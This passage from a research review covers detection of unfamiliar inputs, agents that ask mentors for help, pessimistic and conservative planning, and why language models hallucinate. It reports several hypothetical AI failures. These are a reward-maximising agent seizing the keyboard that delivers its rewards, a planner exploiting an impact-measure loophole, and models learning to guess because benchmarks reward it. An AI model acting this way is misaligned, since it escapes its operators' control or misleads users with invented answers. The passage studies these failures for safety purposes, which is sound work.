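Many researchers designed special training methods for open-set recognition, in which a classifier must label images from known categories and recognise images from unknown ones. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) asked how much of the benefit came from better accuracy on the known categories. They trained a small network on some of the categories in a dataset, such as six of the ten in CIFAR-10, and tested whether it could recognise images from the rest as unknown. Across the standard datasets and three training methods, accuracy on the known categories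 correlated at 0.95 with AUROC for detecting unknown ones.

They repeated the test with larger networks trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, using two further sets of 1,000 categories as unknowns. The correlation was 0.88 for unknown categories close in meaning to the known ones and 0.63 for more distant ones. Then they improved the plain baseline with longer training, more varied alterations of the training images and other standard techniques, and scored inputs by the maximum logit. The improved baseline beat the best published results on four of six benchmarks. Much of the specialised methods' apparent advantage had come from comparing them with poorly trained classifiers.

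Higher accuracy doesn't always improve detection, however. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image network. The versions had the same architecture and training images and differed only in training method. Detection on eight unfamiliar datasets improved with accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, and then declined slightly. Krumpl and colleagues link the decline to aggressive techniques such as blending training images, which compress the features and make familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap more.

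The decline is small, with a rank correlation of −0.08, so the safer conclusion is that accuracy stops being informative. The rise also comes largely from networks trained to resist deliberately altered images. This training lowers their accuracy and brings their scores closer together. No detector was best across all the networks, so an engineer can't assume that the best detector in published results on a standard network will also be best for a network trained in another way.

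### Missing features and new ones

*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) offers an explanation for why label scores can be used to detect unfamiliar inputs. A network learns features that distinguish its known categories. An object from a new category activates fewer of these features, so its highest label score is lower. On this account, the network detects the absence of familiar features and may be unable to detect new ones.

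They tested the idea on photographs where the main object's outline was known. They trained a network on eight categories and held out seven, including cats and buses. To find which features responded to the object, they blurred it and left the background alone. They then calculated how much each kind of feature lowered the top score on photographs from the new categories. In the photograph with the lowest top score, features that respond to the object and count in favour of the label accounted for a drop of 6.2, and all other features accounted for a drop of 1.3. Across the 857 photographs from new categories, these object features explained nearly all the variation in the top score.

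The hypothesis also predicts that hiding a familiar object should make it look new. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the objects in familiar photographs, AUROC fell from 67% to 54%, close to chance. A third test supported their recommendation to train on extra categories. A network trained on ten CIFAR-100 categories detected ten new ones with an AUROC of 76%. When they added 80 other categories to the training but still scored inputs only on the original ten, AUROC rose to 89%. The extra categories made the network learn more specific features, which new objects were less likely to share.

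As part of their evidence, they cite findings that new objects produce smaller features overall, but Müller and Hein found that this isn't generally true of ImageNet models. The hypothesis can still hold in a narrower form, because a label's score depends on the features that count towards that label, not on the total size of all the features.

Dietterich and Guyer point out that a detector of this kind will fail when an image contains both a familiar object and a new one. The familiar object activates all the usual features, so the score stays high. A photograph of an ordinary burrito with a battery beside it would pass. This is a serious weakness for learning a conservative concept, since the hazards in the burrito problem are also extra ingredients in an otherwise complete burrito. Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding the separate objects first and scoring each one, which helps only if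 the object finder detects the new object.

*Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) makes the same diagnosis for anomaly detection and argues that detectors must look for novel features as well as familiar ones. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) think that networks already compute some of the missing information and then discard it. A small weight in the final layer suppresses a feature that does little to distinguish known categories but might reveal an unknown one. COSTARR combines the features from before and after those weights are applied. Rabinowitz and colleagues report significantly better detection than earlier methods across several architectures, and detection worsened when they removed either set of features.

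### Distant and closely related inputs

Current benchmarks separate "far" unfamiliar inputs, such as digits shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles, from "near" ones, such as a new kind of animal. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a standard collection of tests, covers nearly 40 methods on ImageNet. Near inputs are usually harder to detect because a classifier tends to confuse them with known categories at high confidence, a problem Lang describes in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) and calls the "familiarity trap".

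*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) detects unfamiliar images with a model trained on both images and text, comparing each image with texts chosen to represent things outside the known categories.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | AUROC | False-acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits (far) | 100% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (near) | 91.8% | 37.3% |
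| CIFAR-100 | Handwritten digits (far) | 99.97% | 0.01% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 (near) | 84.2% | 60.1% |
| ImageNet | Textures (far) | 96.7% | 18.2% |
| ImageNet | NINCO (near) | 84.2% | 60.9% |

NINCO is a set of difficult images that researchers checked by hand to make sure they show nothing from ImageNet's categories. If the 100 unfamiliar inputs in the earlier example were like these, the detector would catch 39 of them and raise 495 false alarms.

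The labels "near" and "far" mean different things in different benchmarks. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) explains that the CIFAR groups are based on similarity of meaning and appearance, while the ImageNet groups are based on how hard the images are to detect. On ImageNet, "near inputs are harder" is therefore true partly by definition. Inputs that are close in meaning aren't always harder to detect. In *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (2025), most methods did better on near inputs than on far ones. One distance method that excelled on far inputs was weak on near ones, whereas energy and two related methods showed the opposite pattern, so a system that may encounter both kinds can't rely on a detector chosen for one.

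The hardest test so far uses images that were mistakenly included in ImageNet's validation set and belong to none of its 1,000 categories. A recent relabeling effort had found such images, and Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, kept 655 that they could assign to a specific outside category. Every combination of classifier and detector they tested had a false-acceptance rate of at least 51% on these images.

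Leading detectors built on ordinary classifiers accepted the 655 images 3.8 times as often as NINCO images. Since no rate can exceed 100%, those detectors must accept no more than about 26% of NINCO images, far fewer than the image-and-text method above. But the 655 images are an extreme sample, because ImageNet's makers mistook each one for a member of a known category when labelling it. They also come from the same collection as the familiar images, so a detector can't exploit differences in how the pictures were gathered or processed.

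### Whether detectors answer the right question

Li and colleagues argue that no adjustment to these scores will solve the problem, because training a classifier only on known categories doesn't require it to learn what sets them apart from everything else. Confidence and energy scores measure whether the network is uncertain about which known label fits, and distance scores measure whether its features are unusual, but neither directly measures whether the input comes from a different distribution.

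Confidence-type scores can mistake familiar inputs for new ones and new inputs for familiar ones. An ordinary ImageNet photograph that shows two known objects makes a network unsure, and Li and colleagues found that these scores separated such photographs from new ones with an AUROC of only about 60%. A new input can also match one label very well. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another was 96% accurate on its own test set, but its false-acceptance rates on sentence pairs from two other datasets were above 95% and 92%. Across 14 image models trained on ImageNet, confidence-type scores had an average false-acceptance rate above 60%.

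Li and colleagues tested whether distance scores fail because the features lack the necessary information. They trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images with their correct labels. Even the oracle made errors on the harder datasets, which they attribute to familiar and unfamiliar images having indistinguishable features. When they restricted the Mahalanobis score to the combinations of features that worked best for a particular unfamiliar dataset, its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But those combinations made detection worse on other datasets, so a developer who doesn't know which unfamiliar inputs the system will receive can't choose the best ones in advance.

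They also examined several proposed repairs:

- Ensembles and other ways of estimating uncertainty about the right hypothesis detected new categories less well as the amount of familiar data grew, because more data leaves fewer plausible hypotheses to disagree.
- An extra label for "anything else" helped only with inputs like its training examples. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class, could reject bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.
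- Training a network to be unsure on a broad set of outside images improved detection on most datasets, but lowered its accuracy by over 10% on familiar objects in altered conditions, such as noisy photographs.
- Larger models trained on more data did better, but slowly. For the largest, trained on images from across the internet, the oracle's error on the closest unfamiliar images was still above 5%.

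The third result is relevant to what a cautious system should flag. Under the working definition of an unfamiliar input, a difference counts only if it could affect the answer, and noise in a photograph of a dog usually doesn't. Li and colleagues likewise advise developers to decide whether a system should cope with a change or report it, because training for one can make the system worse at the other.

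Their oracle supports a slightly weaker conclusion than the one they draw. They call its errors irreducible for any method that uses the features, but the oracle is a linear classifier, so it shows only what a flat boundary in the final layer can separate. A curved boundary or information from earlier layers might do better. Krumpl and colleagues found that detectors using richer internal representations were more robust across training methods, though still far from reliable. A score can also be useful without measuring exactly the right thing, as the results on inputs far from the training data show.

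Balachandran (2026) partly answers Li and colleagues in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, which describes its findings as complementary to their argument. Balachandran tested a detector on scanned documents and got an AUROC of 33%, far worse than guessing. The network and the detector had both been trained on memos, the class that was supposed to be unfamiliar, so the detector's correct treatment of memos as familiar counted as failure. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the network, AUROC rose to 91%. An audit of 24 standard pairs of datasets suggested that they don't share this flaw, though it flagged one pair that Balachandran considers difficult rather than flawed.

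Some bad results come from badly built tests, and fixing the tests removes them, but detection remains difficult even then. Across 19 settings and seven datasets, a linear classifier trained on the networks' responses, with examples of the unfamiliar class, could pick out that class with an AUROC of 87% to 100%. No detector fitted only to familiar data matched it. The responses contained the information needed to recognise the new class, but finding it took labelled examples of that class, which a deployed system doesn't have for a class it hasn't encountered.

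## What the system does after it abstains

Recognising an unfamiliar input prevents harm only if the system can then do something acceptable. It can ask a mentor, switch to a fallback, or stop. Stopping is often the simplest choice. A program that sorts photographs can leave one unsorted, and a language-model agent can quit a task halfway.

Stopping isn't always safe, though. If a self-driving car's camera picks up something unfamiliar in an empty car park, the car could just stop. If it brakes to a halt in the middle lane of a motorway, the car behind may hit it. At 30 metres per second, it would travel 150 metres while waiting five seconds for a remote operator's answer. It therefore needs a fallback for the wait, such as slowing gradually and moving to the hard shoulder. Even that requires the car to recognise the shoulder and the traffic around it.

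In terms of Chow's rule, the penalty for abstaining depends on the situation. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a crash, 0.001 for stopping in the car park and 0.05 for stopping in the motorway lane. If the chance of a crash from driving on is 1%, the car should stop in the car park but keep going on the motorway.

Plaut recommends caution because a system can often reduce its uncertainty before making an irreversible decision. But waiting doesn't reduce the uncertainty about a coin flip, and sometimes every option is risky. In these cases, he argues, the system should hand the decision to a supervisor, who may still choose to take the risk. He thinks developers shouldn't deploy agents in high-stakes work without at least partial supervision. Since commercial pressure may lead them to do so anyway, he also studies caution without a supervisor.

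### The agent that runs past the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. Researchers use it to study goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but not in use. An agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level collects it about 95% of the time by the end of training. When the coin is somewhere else, the agent still clears gaps and avoids monsters, but it jumps past the coin and continues to the right-hand wall. Like the coffee robot with the vase, it cannot tell from its training which goal people meant.

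*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such an agent would do better if it could ask for help. The mentor was a second agent, trained on levels with the coin in random places. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the mentor chose the first agent's action for that step. The researchers ran 1,000 levels for each rule and compared how often the agent reached the coin at a given rate of asking.

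Five of the rules used the agent's confidence, for example by asking for help whenever the probability of its preferred action fell below a threshold. All five did better than no help, and they did not differ significantly from each other. However, the agent rarely asked for help when it reached the coin, and asked most often at the right-hand wall, after it had gone wrong.

The agent's confidence also seems to have barely changed in response to the shift. Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds from its confidence on ordinary levels, so that a threshold at the 20th percentile would make it ask on 20% of steps there. On the altered levels, it still asked on nearly 20% of steps. If its confidence had reflected the moved coin, it should have asked more often.

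The researchers then tried Deep SVDD, a one-class detector that trains a network to fit its representations of familiar inputs into the smallest possible ball. It worked better than the confidence rules when it used the agent's internal features, but only barely when it used the raw game image, where the coin takes up very few pixels. Asking at random steps clearly beat the confidence rules and roughly matched the detectors.

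To see whether a better rule was possible, they trained two controllers directly on the altered levels to choose between the agent and the mentor at each step. Both did far better than every other rule, and better than the mentor alone. The controller that received the game image chose the mentor 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The controller that received only the agent's internal features chose the mentor 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, mostly near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be.

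Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all. In training, the agent could succeed by going right, so it didn't need to learn about coins. If this inference is correct, a rule based on those features can't detect that the coin has moved. The controllers were trained on the altered levels, so their results show only that a good rule exists. A deployed agent couldn't learn it in the same way.

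### When the mentor takes over

Czempin and colleagues (2026) changed the experiment so that the mentor finishes the level once the agent asks for help. Plaut, who worked on both studies, reports the results in his research agenda. The new study also used a different random baseline, which decides at the start of each level whether to call the mentor. If it calls the mentor in half of the levels, its average return is halfway between the agent's and the mentor's, and a useful rule for asking for help has to beat that.

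| Rule for asking | 2024: mentor helps for one step | 2026: mentor finishes the level |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | Better than no help, worse than random steps | One of the two best |
| Random steps | About as good as the one-class detectors | One of the two best |
| One-class detector | Better than low confidence, but barely so on raw images | No better than choosing levels at random |
| Ensemble of networks | Not tested | No better than choosing levels at random |

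Asking for help at random steps works better than asking in random levels because an agent that has missed the coin keeps playing for longer. If the agent has a 1% chance of asking at each step, it has a 39% chance of asking during a level that takes 50 steps and a 99% chance during one that takes 500. It therefore asks the mentor more often in the levels where it is failing. Plaut compares this to asking for help after working on a task for a while without solving it.

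The change in the kind of help given may also explain why low confidence did so much better in 2026. When help lasts only one step, an agent that first asks at the wall gains little, because it has to ask repeatedly to get back to the coin. If the mentor takes over, one request is enough, even if it comes late.

Plaut suggests that the detectors failed because a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than researchers usually test. He describes even the best methods as only moderately successful. He also points out that random steps worked because going to the wall does no harm in CoinRun, and proposes a version in which the agent dies if it reaches the wrong goal, which would make asking late useless. The agent also never learned from the mentor's help, so it would make the same mistake in the next level.

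### Avoiding catastrophe by asking

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a setting where a single mistake can do irreparable harm. In each of T rounds, an agent sees an input and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who demonstrates what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, but the agent never observes this probability and learns only from the demonstrations. It aims to maximise the product of these probabilities over the T rounds, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in all of them.

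Plaut and colleagues require the total gap between the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent's to approach zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. This is much stricter than the usual goal in learning theory, where the average loss per round must shrink towards zero. The stricter goal matters because an agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. The share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor for help must also approach zero.

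The agent needs some way to apply what it has learned to new inputs. The researchers assume "local generalization", which means that the mentor's action for one input is almost as safe for a similar one. If μ(x, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a on input x, and m(x) is the mentor's action, the assumption is that

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

for some constant L. With L = 0.1 and two inputs 0.02 apart, copying the mentor's action from one to the other changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.2 percentage points.

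Whether this assumption is realistic depends on how one measures similarity. In his agenda, Plaut gives the example of spots on an X-ray, where 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually mean similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, an encoding that treated size as a single number would violate the assumption. A better encoding would place the two spots far apart, but choosing it would require knowing about the jump.

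Local generalization isn't enough by itself. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the range is divided into 10,000 sections. The right action for each section is chosen independently, so asking about one section doesn't help the system choose in the others. The wrong action is slightly dangerous in the middle of a section and harmless at its edges. With L = 1, the wrong action causes catastrophe with an average probability of 1 in 40,000.

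Over a million rounds, an agent that asks 1,000 times leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored. If it guesses wrong in half of those, it takes the wrong action about 450,000 times, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 0.001%, while the mentor would be certain to avoid it. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero fails in this way, because the number of sections can always be chosen based on the number of questions.

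The agent can succeed if the mentor's behaviour also comes from a known family of policies that is simple enough to learn. A family with finite VC dimension is simple enough if the inputs are not too concentrated on particular points. A family with finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition designed for sequences, is simple enough even if an adversary chooses every input exactly.

Their algorithm has two parts. The first limits how many mistakes the agent makes. It gives each candidate policy a weight and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor. It asks the mentor for help at random moments to get the information it needs, and otherwise proposes the action of a policy drawn according to the weights. The second part limits how dangerous each mistake can be by checking the proposed action before the agent takes it. It finds the nearest earlier input on which the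 mentor demonstrated that action, and asks for help if that input is too far from the current one.

With n features and T rounds, the gap in safety shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the share of rounds in which the agent asks shrinks as T^(−1/(4n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. The table gives these factors for a million rounds. They show how quickly extra features weaken the guarantee, but they aren't actual probabilities.

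| Features | Factor for the gap in safety | Factor for the share of rounds with a question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so it means little if the mentor is careless. Plaut, Zhu and Russell think high-stakes systems should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that developers should perhaps avoid applications that have no such mentor.

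*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents whose actions change what happens next, possibly permanently. In Plaut's "Heaven or Hell" example, one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and an agent that can learn only by trying them has to guess. Given a mentor and local generalization, the new algorithm's average reward approaches the mentor's, and, as before, the rate at which it asks for help falls to zero. The researchers believe this may be the first proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown, high-stakes environment without resets.

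Both algorithms need to know the exact distances between situations, which Plaut calls unrealistic. A practical system would have to rely on a detector for unfamiliar inputs instead, but the detectors in CoinRun failed to detect the relevant change.

### Learning with nobody to ask

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with a fallback that always earns 0. The agent already has a policy that works well on familiar inputs. For each new input, it either commits to that policy or abstains. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. When the agent abstains, it doesn't learn what committing would have earned.

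They measure unfamiliarity by an input's distance from a fully familiar point, where committing has a positive reward. They also assume the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. If L = 2, committing at a distance of 10 can't lose more than 20, but at a distance of 1,000 it might lose nearly 2,000.

These assumptions rule out the ordinary method of trying everything once. If very distant inputs are common enough for the average distance to be infinite, an agent that always commits on its first input can have an infinite expected loss. But if all the inputs are extremely far away, a cautious agent can't find out whether its policy works there without risking a catastrophe, so it has to keep abstaining, even if committing would have earned 1 every time.

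Liaw and Plaut's algorithm explores only within a trusted region around the familiar point and abstains outside it. It divides the region into small cubes and commits in each cube until the average reward there is clearly negative, allowing for noise and for variation within the cube. The agent makes mistakes, but each is small enough to make up for over a long run. For a million rounds, the region has a radius of ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8, so with L = 2 a single mistake reduces the total reward by about 28 at most.

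For independent inputs from a fixed distribution, they prove that the average shortfall per round, compared with always choosing correctly, approaches zero. The total shortfall grows at most in proportion to

T^((n+1)/(n+2)) (ln T)^(n+1) + T·P,

where P is the probability that an input is further away than ln T. This is slow even with one feature. If all the constants are 1, the first term only drops below one per round after more than 20 million rounds. Always abstaining never falls short by more than one per round, so before then the bound doesn't show that exploring is worthwhile.

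Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that their model has no truly irreparable errors, because a long enough run can make up for any finite loss. The model therefore doesn't capture errors like a fatal crash. The algorithm also needs to know L and the amount of noise in advance. If it underestimates L, losses inside the trusted region may be much larger than it allows for. The guarantee also requires a fallback that is always safe, so it doesn't cover the car on the motorway.

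### The pessimistic agent

The designs so far measure how far an input is from earlier ones. In 2020, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter proposed an agent that needs no separate detector, because its pessimism under uncertainty leads it to request help. Cohen described the agent in a post.

The agent considers many world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from everything that has happened so far. It gives each model a probability, which it updates as it learns. At every step, it selects a set of models by adding them in order of probability, most probable first, until their total probability reaches a chosen level β. It scores each plan by the lowest expected reward that any model in this set predicts, and picks the plan with the highest score.

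Suppose the agent has three world-models and two burrito recipes. The familiar recipe is the one the mentor uses. The numbers are expected rewards.

| World-model | Probability | Familiar recipe | Unusual recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| B | 30% | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| C, in which the unusual recipe is poisonous | 10% | 0.6 | 0 |

An agent that maximises its average expected reward chooses the unusual recipe, which averages 0.78 against 0.69. So does a pessimistic agent with β = 0.85, because models A and B already cover 90% and the unusual recipe earns at least 0.8 in both. With β = 0.95, the agent must also keep model C. The worst-case reward is then 0 for the unusual recipe and 0.6 for the familiar one, so the agent chooses the familiar one.

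Before acting, the agent decides whether to defer to the mentor. It draws one world-model at random according to the probabilities, along with a model of how the mentor behaves, and calculates what the mentor would earn. It defers if this exceeds its own pessimistic value plus a random positive amount. In the example with β = 0.95, it draws model A or B 90% of the time and expects the mentor to earn 0.7. The agent's pessimistic value is 0.6, so it then defers whenever the random amount is below 0.1. In a new situation, the plausible models make very different predictions, so the agent's own plans have a low value under the worst model, while the mentor's expected earnings are still high under a typical one. As the agent learns, the models' predictions converge and it defers less often.

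Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, pointed out in a comment on the post that uncertainty alone wouldn't produce this caution. He cited an earlier method, Inverse Reward Design, whose agent becomes uncertain about the reward for an unfamiliar "lava" tile. The expected reward is still 0, so the agent has no reason to avoid the tile unless it is also risk-averse.

### What Cohen and Hutter prove

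Their proofs again assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is one of the agent's world-models. Under that assumption, the agent eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor would, and its probability of asking approaches zero.

Their safety theorem covers any event that has never happened before and that a program can recognise within given limits on computation, such as "everyone is probably about to be dead". Designers can build a set of world-models for which, with a high enough β, the agent will almost certainly never take an action that immediately causes the event for the first time. If the event happens, it will be because the mentor caused it. The guarantee covers the agent's whole lifetime. Designers can make the guarantee as close to certain as they like, but more complex events require a higher β.

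The theorem is useful because designers don't have to define the disaster. They only need an upper limit on how much computation it would take to recognise it. But if a mentor ever serves spoiled meat, the theorem no longer protects against serving it again, because the event now has a precedent. The theorem also refers to actions that "immediately" cause a disaster. An action that leads to one years later counts as a separate event, which may be too complex for the theorem to cover.

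Cohen calls the agent "definitely not tractable" because it would have to compare every possible plan across a vast number of possible worlds. He isn't sure how useful it would be, even with unlimited computation, if it were pessimistic enough for people to trust. It would need more observations before it started acting and might never do much better than its mentor. Shah adds that a very high β might make the agent defer every time.

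Cohen suspects that far less pessimism would prevent some of the worst behaviour. Suppose an agent can explain its rewards in two ways, by how satisfied its operators are or by which keys someone presses on a keyboard. If it believes the second explanation, it might seize control of the keyboard. A pessimistic agent that keeps both explanations predicts that this would leave the operators dissatisfied, so it assigns the plan a low value. β only has to be high enough to keep the satisfaction explanation among the plausible ones.

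### Plans made of ordinary steps

Yudkowsky's proposal of conservative planning applies caution to how a system reaches its goal. In an example on Arbital, a system that has to make a burrito prefers buying and cooking ingredients to building nanomachines that assemble one, because people usually make burritos by cooking. In another example, an AI watches human players run around in a game and then has to move a box across a room. It can fly, but it stays on the ground because the players did.

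The purpose is to protect against the failure of another safety measure, not to reduce what the system can do. Suppose designers tell a system to have little effect on the world, but their measure of impact has a loophole that permits turning all matter within reach into pink cars. A plan to do this would include steps such as taking stars apart for materials. No approved plan has included anything like that, so a conservative planner wouldn't take those steps automatically.

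Sometimes the unusual plan is better. The nanomachine, for example, might make the burrito with fewer side effects than any ordinary method. Arbital suggests that the system could then flag the unusual step and show it to a person before acting. The system could flag steps in a plan it has already made, or search from the start for a plan with few unusual steps.

Flagging depends on people checking the flags properly. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of ordinary steps, the usual setting in tests of deep networks. If errors are independent, a plan with 50 ordinary steps has a 92% chance of at least one false alarm, and people who see false alarms in nearly every plan may start approving steps without checking them. Flagging can also miss a dangerous plan if every step in it is ordinary. For example, buying peanuts, grinding them into a sauce and serving it to a guest are all ordinary steps,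 but together they can kill someone with a peanut allergy.

### Searching for loopholes

Yudkowsky himself worries that a strong enough search will find something dangerous that still counts as conservative. This could happen with a planner that is kept close to a learned imitator of its mentor. Suppose the imitator was trained on 1,000 of the mentor's steps, none of them dangerous. This data can show that the mentor rarely takes dangerous steps, but not that it never would. A standard estimate of the chance that the next step is dangerous is 1/1,002, or about 0.1%.

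Now suppose designers let the planner be at most ten times as likely as the imitator to take any kind of step. If dangerous steps score well on its objective, the planner can take one with 1% probability at each step. Over 500 steps, the chance of at least one dangerous step is 99.3%, although the mentor would never have taken any. With a million safe examples, the same calculation gives about 0.5%. The amount of data needed therefore grows with the length of the plan and with how far the planner may depart from the imitator.

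The planner stays within its limit throughout, but the limit keeps it close to an estimate of the mentor, and that estimate allows any behavior the examples haven't ruled out. The pessimistic agent instead counts uncertainty against a step, giving it a low value if any plausible world-model predicts that it is harmful.

Cohen and Hutter's theorem therefore partly addresses the loophole worry. However well the agent searches, it almost certainly won't be the first to cause an event that the theorem covers. But the theorem applies to an agent that nobody can build, and Cohen warns that practical approximations may lose its safety guarantees. He suggests approximating the worst case with an adversary that takes the agent's plan and looks for a simple world-model that fits past observations but predicts a bad outcome for the plan. If the adversary misses the model in which the plan is harmful,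 the agent will overrate the plan and may carry it out.

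## Language models on questions they cannot answer

A language model has an easy fallback for unfamiliar questions, which is to answer "I don't know", but it is difficult to determine when it should do so. These models learn from so much text that it is hard to measure how far a question lies from it, and most developers don't release the text. Plaut therefore uses the model's uncertainty as a proxy for unfamiliarity. This proxy is imperfect because a model can be confident about something its training never covered, or unsure about a familiar question that has no settled answer.

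### What fine-tuning teaches

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word across a vast collection of text. In fine-tuning, it then learns how to respond to users from a much smaller set of examples or rewards. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that a few of those fine-tuning examples largely determine what a model does when it lacks the answer.

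Suppose the fine-tuning data include a question about where an obscure poet was born, with the correct town as the answer. If the model learned nothing about the poet in pretraining, it can still reduce its loss by learning that answers to such questions are names of towns. Kang and colleagues use the term "blind guess" for the single distribution of answers that minimises the total loss over all the unfamiliar examples. When a user later asks about another obscure poet, the model falls back on the blind guess and names a plausible town. If the unfamiliar examples had carried the label "I don't know", the blind guess would have been "I don't know".

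This resembles how ordinary networks drift towards a constant prediction, except that here the constant comes only from the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, not the whole training set.

The researchers measured unfamiliarity by testing the pretrained model before fine-tuning it. For each trivia question, they sampled 12 answers and counted the wrong ones. Calculating this score requires the correct answers, so developers can use it to label training data but not to detect unfamiliar questions once the model is deployed. A question also scores as unfamiliar whenever the model does badly on it, whatever the reason.

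The researchers fine-tuned several copies of Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, changing only the labels in the training data. In one test, which used multiple-choice questions, the first version of the data had correct answers spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second version, the answers to unfamiliar questions were all B or C. As test questions became less familiar, the model trained on the first version drifted towards equal probabilities for all four letters, and the model trained on the second drifted towards 50% B and 50% C.

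The trivia test had three versions:

| Labels in the fine-tuning data | Behaviour as test questions become less familiar |
|---|---|
| The correct answer to every question | More and more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, correct answers for the rest | More and more abstentions |
| The same number of "I don't know" labels, placed at random | No change in how often the model abstains |

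Fine-tuning only on correct answers taught the first model to invent answers. The third model shows that the number of "I don't know" labels matters less than which questions receive them, so a developer has to find out what the model has failed to learn before labelling anything.

Rewards had the same effect. In another version of the experiment, a correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. With four options, a random guess earns 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75 points on average. When abstaining also lost 3 points, guessing was the better choice on a question the model could not answer, and the model increasingly guessed. When abstaining had no penalty, it increasingly abstained.

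### A conservative reward model

When a model asked for a biography has learned only some of the facts, it should include those and leave out the rest rather than reply "I don't know." Writing the ideal partial answer for every example would be expensive, so developers often train the language model to earn high scores from a reward model, a second network that scores texts.

The reward model also receives unfamiliar inputs. Kang and colleagues argue that its overestimates do more harm than its underestimates. If it gives a false claim a high score, training pushes the language model to produce more claims like it, an example of Goodhart's curse. Kang and colleagues therefore built a conservative reward model that gives lower scores to texts it can't assess.

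Their method relies on the same blind guess. They had the language model write biographies and plot summaries, and an automated fact-checker scored each text, adding 2 points for every true fact and subtracting 3 for every false one. They then trained a reward model, which was a copy of the same pretrained model, to predict these scores. On subjects that neither copy had learned about, the texts were mostly wrong, so nearly all the unfamiliar examples had low scores and the reward model learned to give unfamiliar texts low scores. An ordinary reward model, trained on texts by the stronger GPT-3.5, learned to overrate unfamiliar claims because its training data included such claims with high scores.

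| Share of stated facts that were true | Imitating reference texts | Ordinary reward model | Conservative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Film and book plots | 45% | 54% | 80% |

Training with either reward model produced about the same number of true facts, so the improvement came from leaving out false ones. For the little-known series *Sam and Friends*, the model that imitated reference texts described a small yellow dog living with a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the conservative reward model wrote only that the series consisted of short films featuring puppets.

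The same fact-checker supplied the training scores and the final grades, so some of the gain could come from the models learning its quirks. Each model also had a single narrow task. Kang and colleagues leave open how models respond to questions that are only partly familiar, which probably make up a large share of what people ask.

### Why most tests reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why models still guess after so much work on stopping them. Pretraining would cause errors even if every sentence in the data were true. For example, birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one it has never seen. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, if 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear only once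 indicates how many others never appear. A model that always output "I don't know" would avoid these errors but be useless at predicting text.

Later training is supposed to remove the errors, but developers compare models on tests that discourage abstaining. A typical test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, so a model maximizes its expected score by never abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, allowed partial credit, but its scale might still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing invented facts.

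They propose stating a confidence target t in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, while one with a 70% chance is worth −0.2. (The 2025 preprint misprints this penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at two-thirds.)

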